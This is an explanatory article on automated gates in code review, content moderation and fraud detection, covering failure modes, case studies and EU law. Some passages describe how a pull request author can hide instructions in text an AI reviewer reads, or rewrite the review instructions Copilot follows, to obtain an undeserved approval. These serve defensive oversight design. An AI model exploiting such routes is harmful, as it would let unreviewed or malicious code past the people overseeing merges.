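# AI systems that approve, block or publish: how automated gates fail in code review, content moderation and fraud detection, and how to oversee them

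## What an automated gate is and how it fails differently from an ordinary service

An automated gate is a step in a workflow that decides whether an item, such as a code change, post, account or payment, goes ahead. Its verdict is pass, block, or hold for review, which means a person looks at the item before anything more happens to it. Email spam filters and the software that declines a card at the till are both automated gates.

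In most gates that use a trained model, the model gives each item a score and the operator sets the threshold at which the gate blocks. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a payment gate at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that grades each transaction from 1 to 5 for risk and blocks at 4 or higher. Some scales run the other way. Cloudflare's *Bot score* documents a product that separates human web visitors from automated ones. Its scale runs from 1 to 99, and any score under 30 counts as automated or likely automated.

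Suppose a gate checks 10,000 payments in a day and 100 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all incoming items that are bad, is 1 per cent. The gate blocks 150 payments, of which 60 are fraudulent. The other 90 should have passed; they are wrongful blocks, or false positives. The 40 fraudulent payments that went through are wrongful passes, or false negatives. Precision is the share of blocked items that were bad, here 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of bad items that the gate blocked, here 60 out of 100, or 60 per cent.

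Banks often quote the false positive rate as well, which is the share of *good* items that the gate blocks. On the invented day that is 90 out of 9,900, a little under 1 per cent. The gate stops fewer than one honest payment in a hundred, yet most of the payments it stops are honest, because the base rate of fraud is low. Plain accuracy is misleading here. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, studied applications to open accounts at a large retail bank, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent, and pointed out that a model that labels every application honest is right almost 99 per cent of the time.

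All these figures depend on someone finding out later what each item really was. This finding is called the label. For example, a customer who disputes a card charge supplies a label.

### What the gate decides, and who pays for its mistakes

In code review the item is a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging. The gate decides whether the change is merged, goes back to its author or waits for a person to review it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a May 2026 post on the company's reliability work, describes an AI reviewer that checks the whole codebase against internal engineering rules and sends anything that may break them to additional manual review. A wrongful block delays a developer by some hours and may frustrate them, while a wrongful pass affects everyone who depends on the software, which in Cloudflare's case includes millions of people who have never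 heard of the company.

A moderation gate decides whether a post or an account stays up. Meta, for example, keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged, and can set a bank to delete every match, cover it with a warning or leave it alone. A wrongful block harms the person who posted, whose account sometimes also gets a strike, and the readers who would have seen the post. When the gate wrongly lets a post through, the harm falls on others, such as people the post threatens. Either error affects the platform mostly indirectly, through complaints and bad press.

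A payment gate has to decide before the money moves, and its operator feels the effects of both kinds of error directly. If it blocks an honest customer, they can't pay or are shut out of their account, and may take their business elsewhere. Pombal and colleagues note that banks usually cap the false positive rate at 5 per cent for this reason. When a fraudulent payment gets through, the account holder, the merchant or the bank takes the loss.

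### Valid answers that are wrong

An ordinary service, such as one that looks up an account balance, mostly fails by returning an error, answering late or crashing. Engineers can detect these failures by sending the service a simple request with a known answer, counting failures and delays, and setting an alert for when the count passes a limit. The lecture notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), written for a Stanford course, separate these operational expectations from a machine-learning system's other obligation, which is to be right often enough. A gate can meet every operational expectation and still be wrong too often. For example, it can return the verdict "block" for a genuine payment, on time and in the correct format.

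In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, a single file caused both kinds of failure. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management model scores every request, and website owners write rules that block or challenge visitors based on the score. The model relies on a "feature file", which lists the traits it considers. Because bots change their behaviour quickly, the system regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to machines across the whole network.

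Cloudflare (2025) reported on the same day that the sequence began at 11:05 UTC, when engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could explicitly see some underlying tables to which they already had implicit access. The query that built the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying a database. Only one set of columns had been visible before the change, but now the query also returned those of the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, and the new version exceeded the maximum of 200 for which the software reading it had reserved memory.

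The effect on visitors depended on the proxy, the program that handles each request as it crosses the network. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one. The code on the newer proxy could not handle an oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors got a 5xx error, which signals a fault on the server's side. The older proxy reported no error, but it failed to compute bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero.

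Cloudflare's documentation says a bot score of zero means "not computed", but a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zero. Customers with rules against bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

The newer proxy's errors were much easier to detect than the wrongful refusals caused by the zeros. The errors reached customers' traffic at 11:28, an automated test caught the problem at 11:31, and engineers were investigating a minute later. Outsiders could count the errors too. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from ThousandEyes, a firm that measures internet services from many locations, records a sharp rise in them from about 11:30. On a normal day, one of the firm's test requests had received a "forbidden" response and a page asking the visitor to prove they were human. Because a bot gate is supposed to refuse some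 requests, a wrongful refusal looks the same from outside as a correct one. Cloudflare published a chart of the 5xx errors but no figure for the visitors shut out by the zeros.

Finding the cause took about two hours, even though the errors were visible. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, and the team suspected an attack. At 13:05 engineers switched two internal services back to the older proxy, where the fault did less damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new feature files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier file that worked. The last affected services returned to normal at 17:06.

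Cloudflare finished its repair programme in the spring of 2026. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic health checks and reversal if the checks fail. A machine that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one; if it has none, it fails open, letting traffic through unchecked. These measures would have contained the crash, but they can miss a file that loads normally and produces wrong scores. Staged release catches such a file only if the health checks cover the scores, for example the share of requests scored zero, as well as errors.

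### Five differences an operator has to deal with

When an automated gate gives a wrong verdict, no alarm goes off. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. In 14.5 per cent of the severe AI incidents that the researchers read closely, the model ran without error but returned a bad result. Some of these incidents involved gates in the strict sense, namely content filters that let harmful text through or stopped harmless text.

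The gap exists partly because the services are new. Nearly half of the AI services in the study were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools designed for other software. Model output is also hard to monitor. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), Murphy and Underwood argue that an alert has to rest on a number with a stable acceptable range, and that the quality of a model's output rarely provides one. Both have spent years running large computing systems, and Underwood founded the teams that keep Google's machine learning reliable. They cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in live use. As a result, the public detects many of these incidents first, a pattern Underwood had already described in *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021).

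When an automated gate blocks something, its operators seldom find out whether the block was correct. If a bank refuses to open an account, it never sees whether the applicant would have used it for fraud. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up, which is what a bail risk score is supposed to predict.

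A gate's operator learns less about wrongful blocks than about wrongful passes, because a wrongful pass eventually leads a victim to complain, while a wrongful block may leave no evidence of the mistake. Tan and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to train their system on its unnecessary blocks. They had no outcomes for payments at risk level 4, which the gate had stopped, so they had to estimate them from payments at level 3, which it had let through. Labels for payments that go through also arrive slowly, since customers typically have one to three months to dispute a charge.

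The difficulty is less severe in code review and content moderation. Someone can still go back and judge a rejected pull request, or a removed post if the platform keeps a copy. That takes time, and nobody does it unless the operator has planned for it.

A third difference is that an automated gate repeats one fault across every case it touches, whereas a human moderator who misjudges a cartoon removes only that cartoon. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes an example. The cartoon reworked the crest of Colombia's national police to show officers beating a person on the ground. Reviewers added it to a bank of images associated with criminal organisations, even though it broke no rule and Meta's procedure requires two reviewers to agree. The system turned the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and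 removed identical copies wherever it found them, including one in a comment that had been on Facebook for 16 months.

Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times. Each successful appeal restored a post but left the image in the bank. Meta did have an alarm for this. A system that watched for banked images with many successful appeals alerted an engineering team, but a month later nobody had acted on the alert. Meta removed the image from the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board had picked up the case. Meta said in its follow-up to the decision, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns of this kind. Meta did not allow the Board to disclose the total number of removals.

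People also adapt to a gate, whereas they have no reason to adapt to a service that looks up account balances. Fraudsters, for example, vary their attempts until one gets through. Engineers use the word "drift" for any change in the incoming items, or in what they mean, that makes a gate less accurate. Drift can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate, as when shoppers buy lighter clothes in spring. Drift caused by an opponent is worse because the opponent is looking for the gate's weak points.

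Tan and colleagues examined nine weeks of payments. In the eighth week, 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds belonged to one coordinated attack with small amounts, and a conventional classifier missed much of it. Retraining the classifier periodically raised its recall on the attack by only 9.2 percentage points, because the newest version still predated the pattern. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent behaviour scored 38.4 points above the original classifier, so some designs do cope with new kinds of fraud. On a separate group of high-value frauds, however, the same language model scored 16.4 points below the classifier until the researchers added rules derived from its earlier mistakes.

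Pombal and colleagues tested what happens to fraud models when fraudsters adapt. They added two artificial signals to the bank's data that made fraud easier to spot in one group of applicants, then made the signals worthless in the test period, as if the fraudsters had caught on. The models that had looked best beforehand were no longer the best or the fairest between groups, because they had relied on the two signals and failed to learn other useful patterns in the data. An operator who chose a model on past performance would have chosen badly, and could not have known this from the past data alone.

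The last difference is that operators retrain a gate on recent data that its own verdicts have shaped. According to Pombal and colleagues, fraud detection models are commonly retrained with blocked applications labelled as confirmed fraud. Each wrongful block then trains the model to block more people like the applicant.

The experiment covered four rounds of training on historical applications whose real labels were known. An operator would have seen the false positive rate stay at the intended 5 per cent, because the operator's check used the same contaminated labels. The true rate for older applicants was 8 per cent in the first round and reached 30 per cent by the last. Setting separate thresholds for each age group, a standard correction for unfairness, did not stop the disparity between the groups from growing. Discarding older data narrowed the gap between the apparent and true rates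 but made the disparity between the groups worse.

Discarding the blocked items also has a drawback, because it loses the information they contain. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fraud gate for online shopping that learns from both approved and blocked transactions. Over a four-month test, its precision, weighted by transaction value, averaged 3.36 points higher than that of a version trained only on approved transactions. The paper still cautions against treating its estimates for blocked transactions as true labels. If the old gate blocked transactions for reasons the new models cannot observe, its bias can carry over.

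### How much of the trouble is ordinary software trouble

Automated gates still need the practices that keep ordinary services reliable. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, and found that most of its outages had causes that were not specific to machine learning (60 out of 96, according to the Stanford lecture notes). Typical causes were a scheduler that ran jobs wrongly or a step that joined data from two sources incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), also from Google, classifies 30 per cent of the failures in the same study as inherent to machine learning and 40 per cent as inherent to distributed systems, meaning software spread over many machines. The two sets of figures do not quite match, probably because the sources sort the cases by different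 questions, but machine learning accounts for a minority of failures in both.

How far this applies to gates is less certain. The evidence comes from one pipeline at one company, and that pipeline may not have made the kind of decisions a gate makes. A more serious limitation is that a study of outages can include only failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. Wrong verdicts that nobody spotted are missing from the 96, and those are the most likely to be specific to machine learning. The lecture notes also predict that the machine-learning share will rise as the surrounding tools mature. By 2025, Underwood himself had written with Murphy that the classical methods do not transfer easily.

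Still, much of what looks like bad judgement by a model starts as an ordinary fault. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, observed that once a model is stable, its quality problems often come from stalled data pipelines, scarce computing resources or wrong settings. The zeros of 18 November came from a query that lacked the name of a database, not from an error by the bot model. A routine check of the file's length before it was sent to the network would have prevented the crashes on the newer proxy and the wrongful blocks on the older one.

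## Choosing which decisions the gate may take alone

Before anyone sets a threshold or tests a model, the operator has to decide what the gate may do without a person. At the low end of a rough scale, the gate can only comment on an item, and people are free to ignore the comment. With more authority, it can hold an item until someone has looked at it, block it outright, or approve it without human review. At the high end, it can penalise the account behind the item, for example by suspending a user.

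In code review, approving a change needs stronger justification than blocking it, because a change stays out of the codebase until somebody approves it. On a social network or in a card payment system, posts and payments go through unless something stops them, so approval is routine and blocking needs the stronger justification.

Four questions help an operator decide whether to give a gate more autonomy: whether someone can undo the gate's action, which kind of error does more harm, whether anyone will notice a mistake, and whether the affected person can object.

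Engineers can undo most merged code changes within minutes by merging a second change, called a revert, that cancels the first. But a revert does not bring back customer data that the first change deleted or make a leaked password secret again. A platform can restore a post announcing a protest, but perhaps only after the protest has taken place.

In code review, a wrongful approval usually does more harm than a wrongful block and is harder to notice. A blocked developer spots the mistake at once, while an approved security hole can go unnoticed for months. A code gate can therefore block a change on weaker evidence than it needs to approve one. The two errors are harder to compare when a bank screens new accounts, because the bank never sees how the applicants it refused would have used their accounts.

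A developer who disagrees with a gate can usually ask a colleague to override it. A suspended user may have lost their way to complain, and the suspension also blocks everything they would have posted next. Being able to object is also of limited use if nobody uses the objections to correct the gate, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. Account penalties do badly on most of these questions, so a person should normally confirm them. When a fraudster may be emptying an account, a short automatic freeze that a person reviews the same day is a workable compromise.

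Code review provides the best examples of operators giving a gate more autonomy, because several companies have recently let AI approve code changes and published their results.

### How a pull request gets merged

A developer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request, which has a title and a description and shows the lines the developer added and removed. The project's servers then build the software and run its automated tests, a step called continuous integration.

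Colleagues read the change next. On GitHub, a site for hosting code, a reviewer can leave a comment, approve the change or request changes to it. The author responds by pushing new commits (saved sets of edits), and the reviewers look again. The repository's rules set how many approvals a change needs, and may name "code owners" who must approve any change to certain files. Once the tests have passed and the approvals are in, the author or an automated tool merges the change. The company then releases it, often to a small share of machines first, and reverts it if something breaks.

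An AI reviewer that only comments does not change how these rules work. An AI reviewer can block a change if its findings can fail a required check, and it can replace a human reviewer if its approval counts towards the required number.

### From comments to approvals

For a long time, the best-known AI code review products only left comments. In August 2025, GitHub documented that reviews by Copilot, its AI assistant, were always comments and never counted towards the required approvals.

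On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't affect merging, but an administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that counts. This power is off by default, and administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, where they can also limit it to certain file paths. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses and someone has to request a fresh review. Without that rule, an author could get a harmless change approved and then add anything to it.

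According to GitHub, Copilot takes its custom review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore rewrite the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. This was a minor weakness while Copilot could only comment, but it matters more now that Copilot can approve changes. An administrator who turns on approvals should keep the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

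When Copilot writes a pull request on GitHub, the person who asked for it cannot give the required approval. The September announcement contains no matching rule for changes that Copilot both wrote and reviewed.

Other vendors have been more cautious. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service, still in preview in August 2026, whose findings neither approve nor block a pull request. It tags each finding by severity, and its entry in GitHub's list of checks always ends as "neutral", which cannot stop a merge. A team that wants a gate can read the number of serious findings from that entry and write its own rule. However, reviews that crash or time out also end as neutral and post no findings, so a rule that treats the absence of findings as a pass would let those changes through unreviewed. Anthropic still advises organisations to require a code owner's approval for each change. Smith (2026)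 reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Claude Ship, a further set of reviewing agents from Anthropic, entered beta in November 2026.

Qodex's *Check Run and merge gating* describes a reviewer that only advises by default but can block merges if the customer opts in. The customer chooses how severe a verified finding must be to block a merge. Some users deliberately keep AI review advisory. For example, a team at the UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's comments are advisory and do not replace the existing approval process.

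Companies that build reviewers for their own use have gone further. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven AI reviewers, specialised in areas such as security and performance, and a coordinating agent that removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. The system approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. Cloudflare had run it on tens of thousands of changes by April 2026. In November, PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, began to let an AI reviewer approve its own maintainers' pull requests. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes this as an open-source version of Meta's internal system, RADAR, and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-analysis firm Sonar describe similar approaches.

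### How Meta scores the risk of a change

RADAR depends on an older model, the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a diff (Meta's word for a pull request) is to cause a production incident, a serious fault that affects users. Meta first used it to relax code freezes, the periods around events such as Black Friday when engineers may not release changes. Meta (2025) reported that during one partner event in 2024 the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back, with minimal effect on users.

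*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the training method. The researchers labelled past changes by whether each had caused an incident. These labels are unusually good because experts at Meta trace every incident to its cause. The training data covered 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 (0.23 per cent) had caused incidents. To keep the model from classifying every change as safe, the researchers resampled the training data until it had five harmless changes for each harmful one. They did not resample the test data, which came from a later period, July to October 2023, so that the model was tested on future changes, as it would be in use.

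The model in use at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, based on about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touched, how many changes its author had already made and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. It could not read code, so it might flag a change that only added comments to a file with a bad history. The researchers compared it with a language model that had been trained on Meta's past changes and received each change's title, test plan and changed code. The language model was fine-tuned to end each example with a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if not. The risk score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the two digits.

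If Meta held the riskiest 5 per cent of changes, ranking them with the language model would catch 26.2 per cent of the incidents, compared with 18.7 per cent using the older formula. At 10 per cent, the figures were 42.3 and 27.9 per cent, and at 50 per cent they were 88.5 and 84.6 per cent.

The test period contained 181,052 changes, and 305 of them caused incidents. The riskiest 5 per cent is about 9,050 changes, of which about 80 caused incidents. Fewer than one in a hundred of these risky changes did serious harm, which is too few to justify blocking them all in ordinary times. Meta blocked them during freezes, but a change's author could wait a few days, reduce the risk or ask a manager for an exception.

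For everyday work, Meta uses the score to flag risky changes for closer review, without stopping the author from merging them. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial covering more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5 per cent. In the treated group, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk, though they could bypass the warning by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk line rose by 9.56 per cent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 per cent. The trial measured the score of the final version, not incidents, so it shows that people altered risky changes but not how much harm they avoided. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), from researchers at Amazon's Prime Video, presents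 a risk score that is likewise meant to flag changes for human review and leave the decision to engineers.

The score is more useful for finding low-risk changes. In the test period, about 35 changes in the half with the safer scores caused incidents, roughly 1 in 2,600.

### What RADAR may approve

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) as a response to the volume of AI-written code. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent and their size roughly doubled, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

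The system first sorts changes by whether they came from fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit across many files, from AI tools, or from people. The AI tools include "runbooks", which are stored instructions for an AI agent to do one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each source has its own cut-off on the Diff Risk Score.

| Source of the change | Default risk cut-off | AI review of each change | What people do |
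|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | None | No | Approve the script once |
| AI runbook on Meta's approved list | Lowest-risk 50% | Yes | May reject the change during a delay before it merges |
| Other AI tools and runbooks | Lowest-risk 20% | Yes | May reject the change during a delay before it merges |
| Human author | Lowest-risk 5% | Yes | Review after merging, or not at all if the change passes stricter checks |

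The cut-off is strictest for people, probably because a runbook does one narrow job many times and builds up a record, whereas a person's next change could be of any kind.

A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it has merged a minimum number of changes with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook may merge per day, at between 10 and 2,000, and permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents. Barring a runbook is the closest thing in code review to penalizing an account, and it is easy to justify because the runbook's changes then go to a human reviewer.

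Human authors must work in an engineering or data role or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and they must belong to an on-call rota for responding to faults. Engineering interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The change must be finished, have acceptable test results and not have been rejected before. It may not contain phrases or touch files on Meta's blocklists.

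Three kinds of code are off limits to both people and AI tools: open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting law, and code for which Meta requires additional reviews.

If a change passes these rules and the risk cut-off, a language model sorts its contents into categories. Safe categories include formatting, added tests and the removal of unused code. Risk signals include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. The model accepts a change only if everything in it falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any risk signal sends the change to a person.

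A change must pass every layer, so the language model's approval cannot override a bad risk score. However, Meta's internal organisations can adjust the layers. One has in effect switched off the risk score for changes made by bots and relies on the language model instead.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the production incident rate. Both rates include changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge itself. Domain experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught them.

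The median review time was 35 per cent lower than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. No duration can fall by more than 100 per cent, so the figure probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

Meta relaxed one of RADAR's risk cut-offs from the lowest-risk 25 per cent to the lowest-risk 50 per cent, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. That may be right, but readers cannot confirm it from the published numbers, because the paper doesn't give separate incident or revert rates for the periods before and after, and other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

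### Vercel, Intercom and smaller deployments

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, uses a simpler gate. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers one repository with more than 400 pull requests a week. A language model reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. High-risk changes, such as those to payments or logins, need a human reviewer, while low-risk ones, such as styling and documentation, get automatic approval. The model has to quote lines from the change before labeling it, so that the label is based on the code and not on the author's description. Changes to 100 or more files always count as high risk, changes to files with code owners always need a human reviewer, and first-time contributors never get automatic approval.

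Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The model labelled 93 per cent of data-integrity changes and 92 per cent of security changes as high risk. The remaining 7 or 8 per cent could have skipped human review unless another rule caught them, so the list of protected files is important to this design.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, splits code review among several AI agents. One checks whether the code does what the description promises, another looks for faulty logic, and others cover safety and known bad patterns. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that 19.2 per cent of pull requests merge with no human reviewer. The system rejects large changes and tells the author to break them up.

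In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) argues against judging a change by its size, because a twelve-line database change can take a service down while thousands of lines of regenerated code may be harmless. The gate North describes, at Rewind, a firm that backs up business data, grades a change by what its AI reviewers find. Ordinary, tested code then turns the findings into a verdict, and the AI cannot override the list of paths that always need a person, such as those for encryption and access rights. About 40 per cent of pull requests qualified for automatic approval in the first two weeks, many of them routine one-line updates to a newer version of an internal library.

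At Customer.io, which makes messaging software, the AI approves more than 60 per cent of pull requests. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the median merge time for these fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, with no production incidents in more than 500 approvals. Bates adds that an approving gate needs more careful engineering than a commenting one, because a bad approval can become an incident rather than just annoy a developer.

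### Why low revert rates are weak evidence

All these companies cite how rarely they have had to revert a change that AI approved, but their gates approve only the easy changes.

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes. Of the 8,000 easy ones, 0.2 per cent are later reverted, and of the 2,000 hard ones, 4 per cent are. A gate approves 6,000 of the easy changes without reading them, and 12 are reverted, a rate of 0.2 per cent. People review the other 2,000 easy changes and all 2,000 hard ones. Of these 4,000 changes, 84 are reverted (4 easy and 80 hard), a rate of 2.1 per cent. The gate looks about ten times safer than the people, but it caught no bugs, and its rate is lower only because it handled no hard changes.

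In Meta's 2023 test data, the half of the changes that the language model scored as safer caused about 35 incidents, roughly one-eighth of the 270 or so caused by the riskier half. Peer review was standard for both halves at the time. RADAR approves changes from the safer end, and its other filters remove more of the difficult work. Much of its fiftyfold advantage could come from this selection, and Adams and colleagues warn that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

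Another problem with Intercom's headline comparison is that it groups code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. The company reports a revert rate of 0.53 per cent for AI-written code on its servers, against 5.39 per cent for code written by people. More than 93 per cent of Intercom's pull requests now come from AI agents, so the few that people still write by hand may be unusually awkward.

Vercel made a fairer comparison, within its low-risk changes. Engineers reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that a person had reviewed. But the reviewed changes were not a random sample. They make up 43 per cent of the low-risk total, the same share that Vercel says received voluntary reviews, and people may ask for a review when they feel unsure of their work. With only two reverts, both would fall in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five even if reviews made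 no difference. Although none of the 671 unreviewed changes was reverted, their true revert rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent.

Reverts also miss some of the harm, because engineers often fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security hole may stay hidden for years. A company could get much better evidence by having human reviewers check a random sample of the changes its gate would approve, without telling them the gate's verdict, and recording what they find. None of these companies reports having done this.

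### How far to go

The argument for more automation starts from the weakness of human review. Before Vercel changed its process, 52 per cent of reviews produced no comments, and people approved 18 per cent of pull requests in under five minutes. These figures are stronger evidence than Intercom's point that people had approved every change that caused an outage, because people used to approve every change, including all the good ones. Still, an approval without comments may just mean that the code was fine, and some authors may take more care when they know a colleague will look.

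Automation can also free people for harder work. After Vercel's change, the wait for a first review of large high-risk pull requests fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent. People still approved about 12 per cent of high-risk changes with little scrutiny, almost the same share as before.

Taken to its end, this reasoning would remove human reviewers altogether. None of the companies described here has gone that far, and Vercel's experience is mixed evidence on whether they should. Only one rollback during its trial was linked to an incident. The model had labelled that change high risk, and a person had then approved it. The person missed the fault, but the model had not found it either and had only flagged the change for closer review.

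One argument for limiting AI to comments is that review does more than find bugs. Danjou (2026) argues in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that AI tools can check whether code does what it is supposed to do, but someone who knows the product has to judge whether the change is worth making. Danjou would still merge trivial updates automatically. Review also spreads knowledge of the code within a team, and Adams and colleagues accept that wider automation could reduce this.

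Security is a stronger reason. Whoever opens a pull request controls the text that the AI reads, and can hide instructions in it. Vercel strips out invisible characters and gives its model no tools, so a successful attack can achieve only an undeserved approval, but that is still serious if the approved change contains malicious code. An attacker has much less to gain from fooling a gate that only comments.

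Even if a company limits AI to commenting on code, people may stop reviewing it, and the company can end up with automatic approval without ever deciding on it. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports on a study of one mid-sized company by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. As AI-written pull requests increased, the share with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

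The published evidence supports automatic approval for narrow classes of change that come from people or tools the company already trusts and that engineers can revert quickly. It does not support automatic approval of changes to logins, payments, stored data or the gate's own rules, where a revert may come too late. Rewind adds a sensible safeguard by letting its gate review changes written by another AI but requiring a person to merge them and take responsibility for them.

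An operator also needs a way to take authority back from the gate. Before its trial, Vercel decided to stop if the revert rate passed 5.1 per cent (three times the repository's normal rate), if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. The revert limit was loose for low-risk changes. Engineers reverted only 0.39 per cent of those they had reviewed, so the revert rate among automatic approvals could have risen to 13 times that level before reaching the limit. Vercel also checked its results against a stricter 1 per cent limit, which is a better model for other operators. They should base the limit on the normal failure rate of the changes the gate approves, not the rate for all changes.

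## Checking what the law requires of automated decisions

Operators need to consider the law as well as engineering when deciding what an automated gate may do, because some decisions legally require a person and others require a stated reason or a way to complain. How much law applies depends mainly on whom the decision affects. Very little law covers a blocked pull request, which delays a colleague. A removed post, suspended account or stopped payment affects a customer or worker, and in the European Union (EU) two or three laws can cover the same decision.

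### Moderation under the Digital Services Act

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to the largest platforms since summer 2023 and to online services generally since 17 February 2024. It allows an automated gate to remove a post with no person involved, but the removal creates several duties for the platform.

A hosting service must give a user a statement of reasons whenever it removes their post, makes it harder to find, stops it earning money or suspends their account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term the post broke and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the post and whether software made the decision. The service must provide the statement no later than the day the restriction starts. It can skip the statement for bulk commercial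 spam, or when it has no contact details for the user.

A model that gives each post a single "harmful" score does not identify which rule the post broke. So the operator needs either a separate score for each rule or a step that matches the post to a rule before the block takes effect.

Services must also publish a report at least once a year that describes their automated moderation and gives indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language, so readers can see if a gate works well in English but badly in Maltese.

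The Act gives no formula for the error rate, and the result depends heavily on which formula is used. For the Colombian police cartoon, 98 per cent of appealed removals were errors, but the rate among all removals could be different, since most users may never have appealed.

Users can complain to an online platform, free of charge, for at least six months after a decision. The Act is stricter about how platforms handle these complaints than about how they make the original decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. The Act sets no minimum time for a person to spend on a complaint, so a platform might argue that quickly approving a model's recommendation is enough. That reading would be risky, because the rule is meant to let a person disagree with the model.

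A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform must take part in good faith, and it pays the body's fees if the user wins, but it does not have to follow the body's decision.

The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after warning them and weighing each case, including how much of the user's total output was illegal and how serious it was. A counter that suspends everyone at the third strike would ignore most of these factors. Small companies are exempt from the reporting, complaint and dispute duties but must still give reasons for their decisions. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

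### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 to any gate that processes personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

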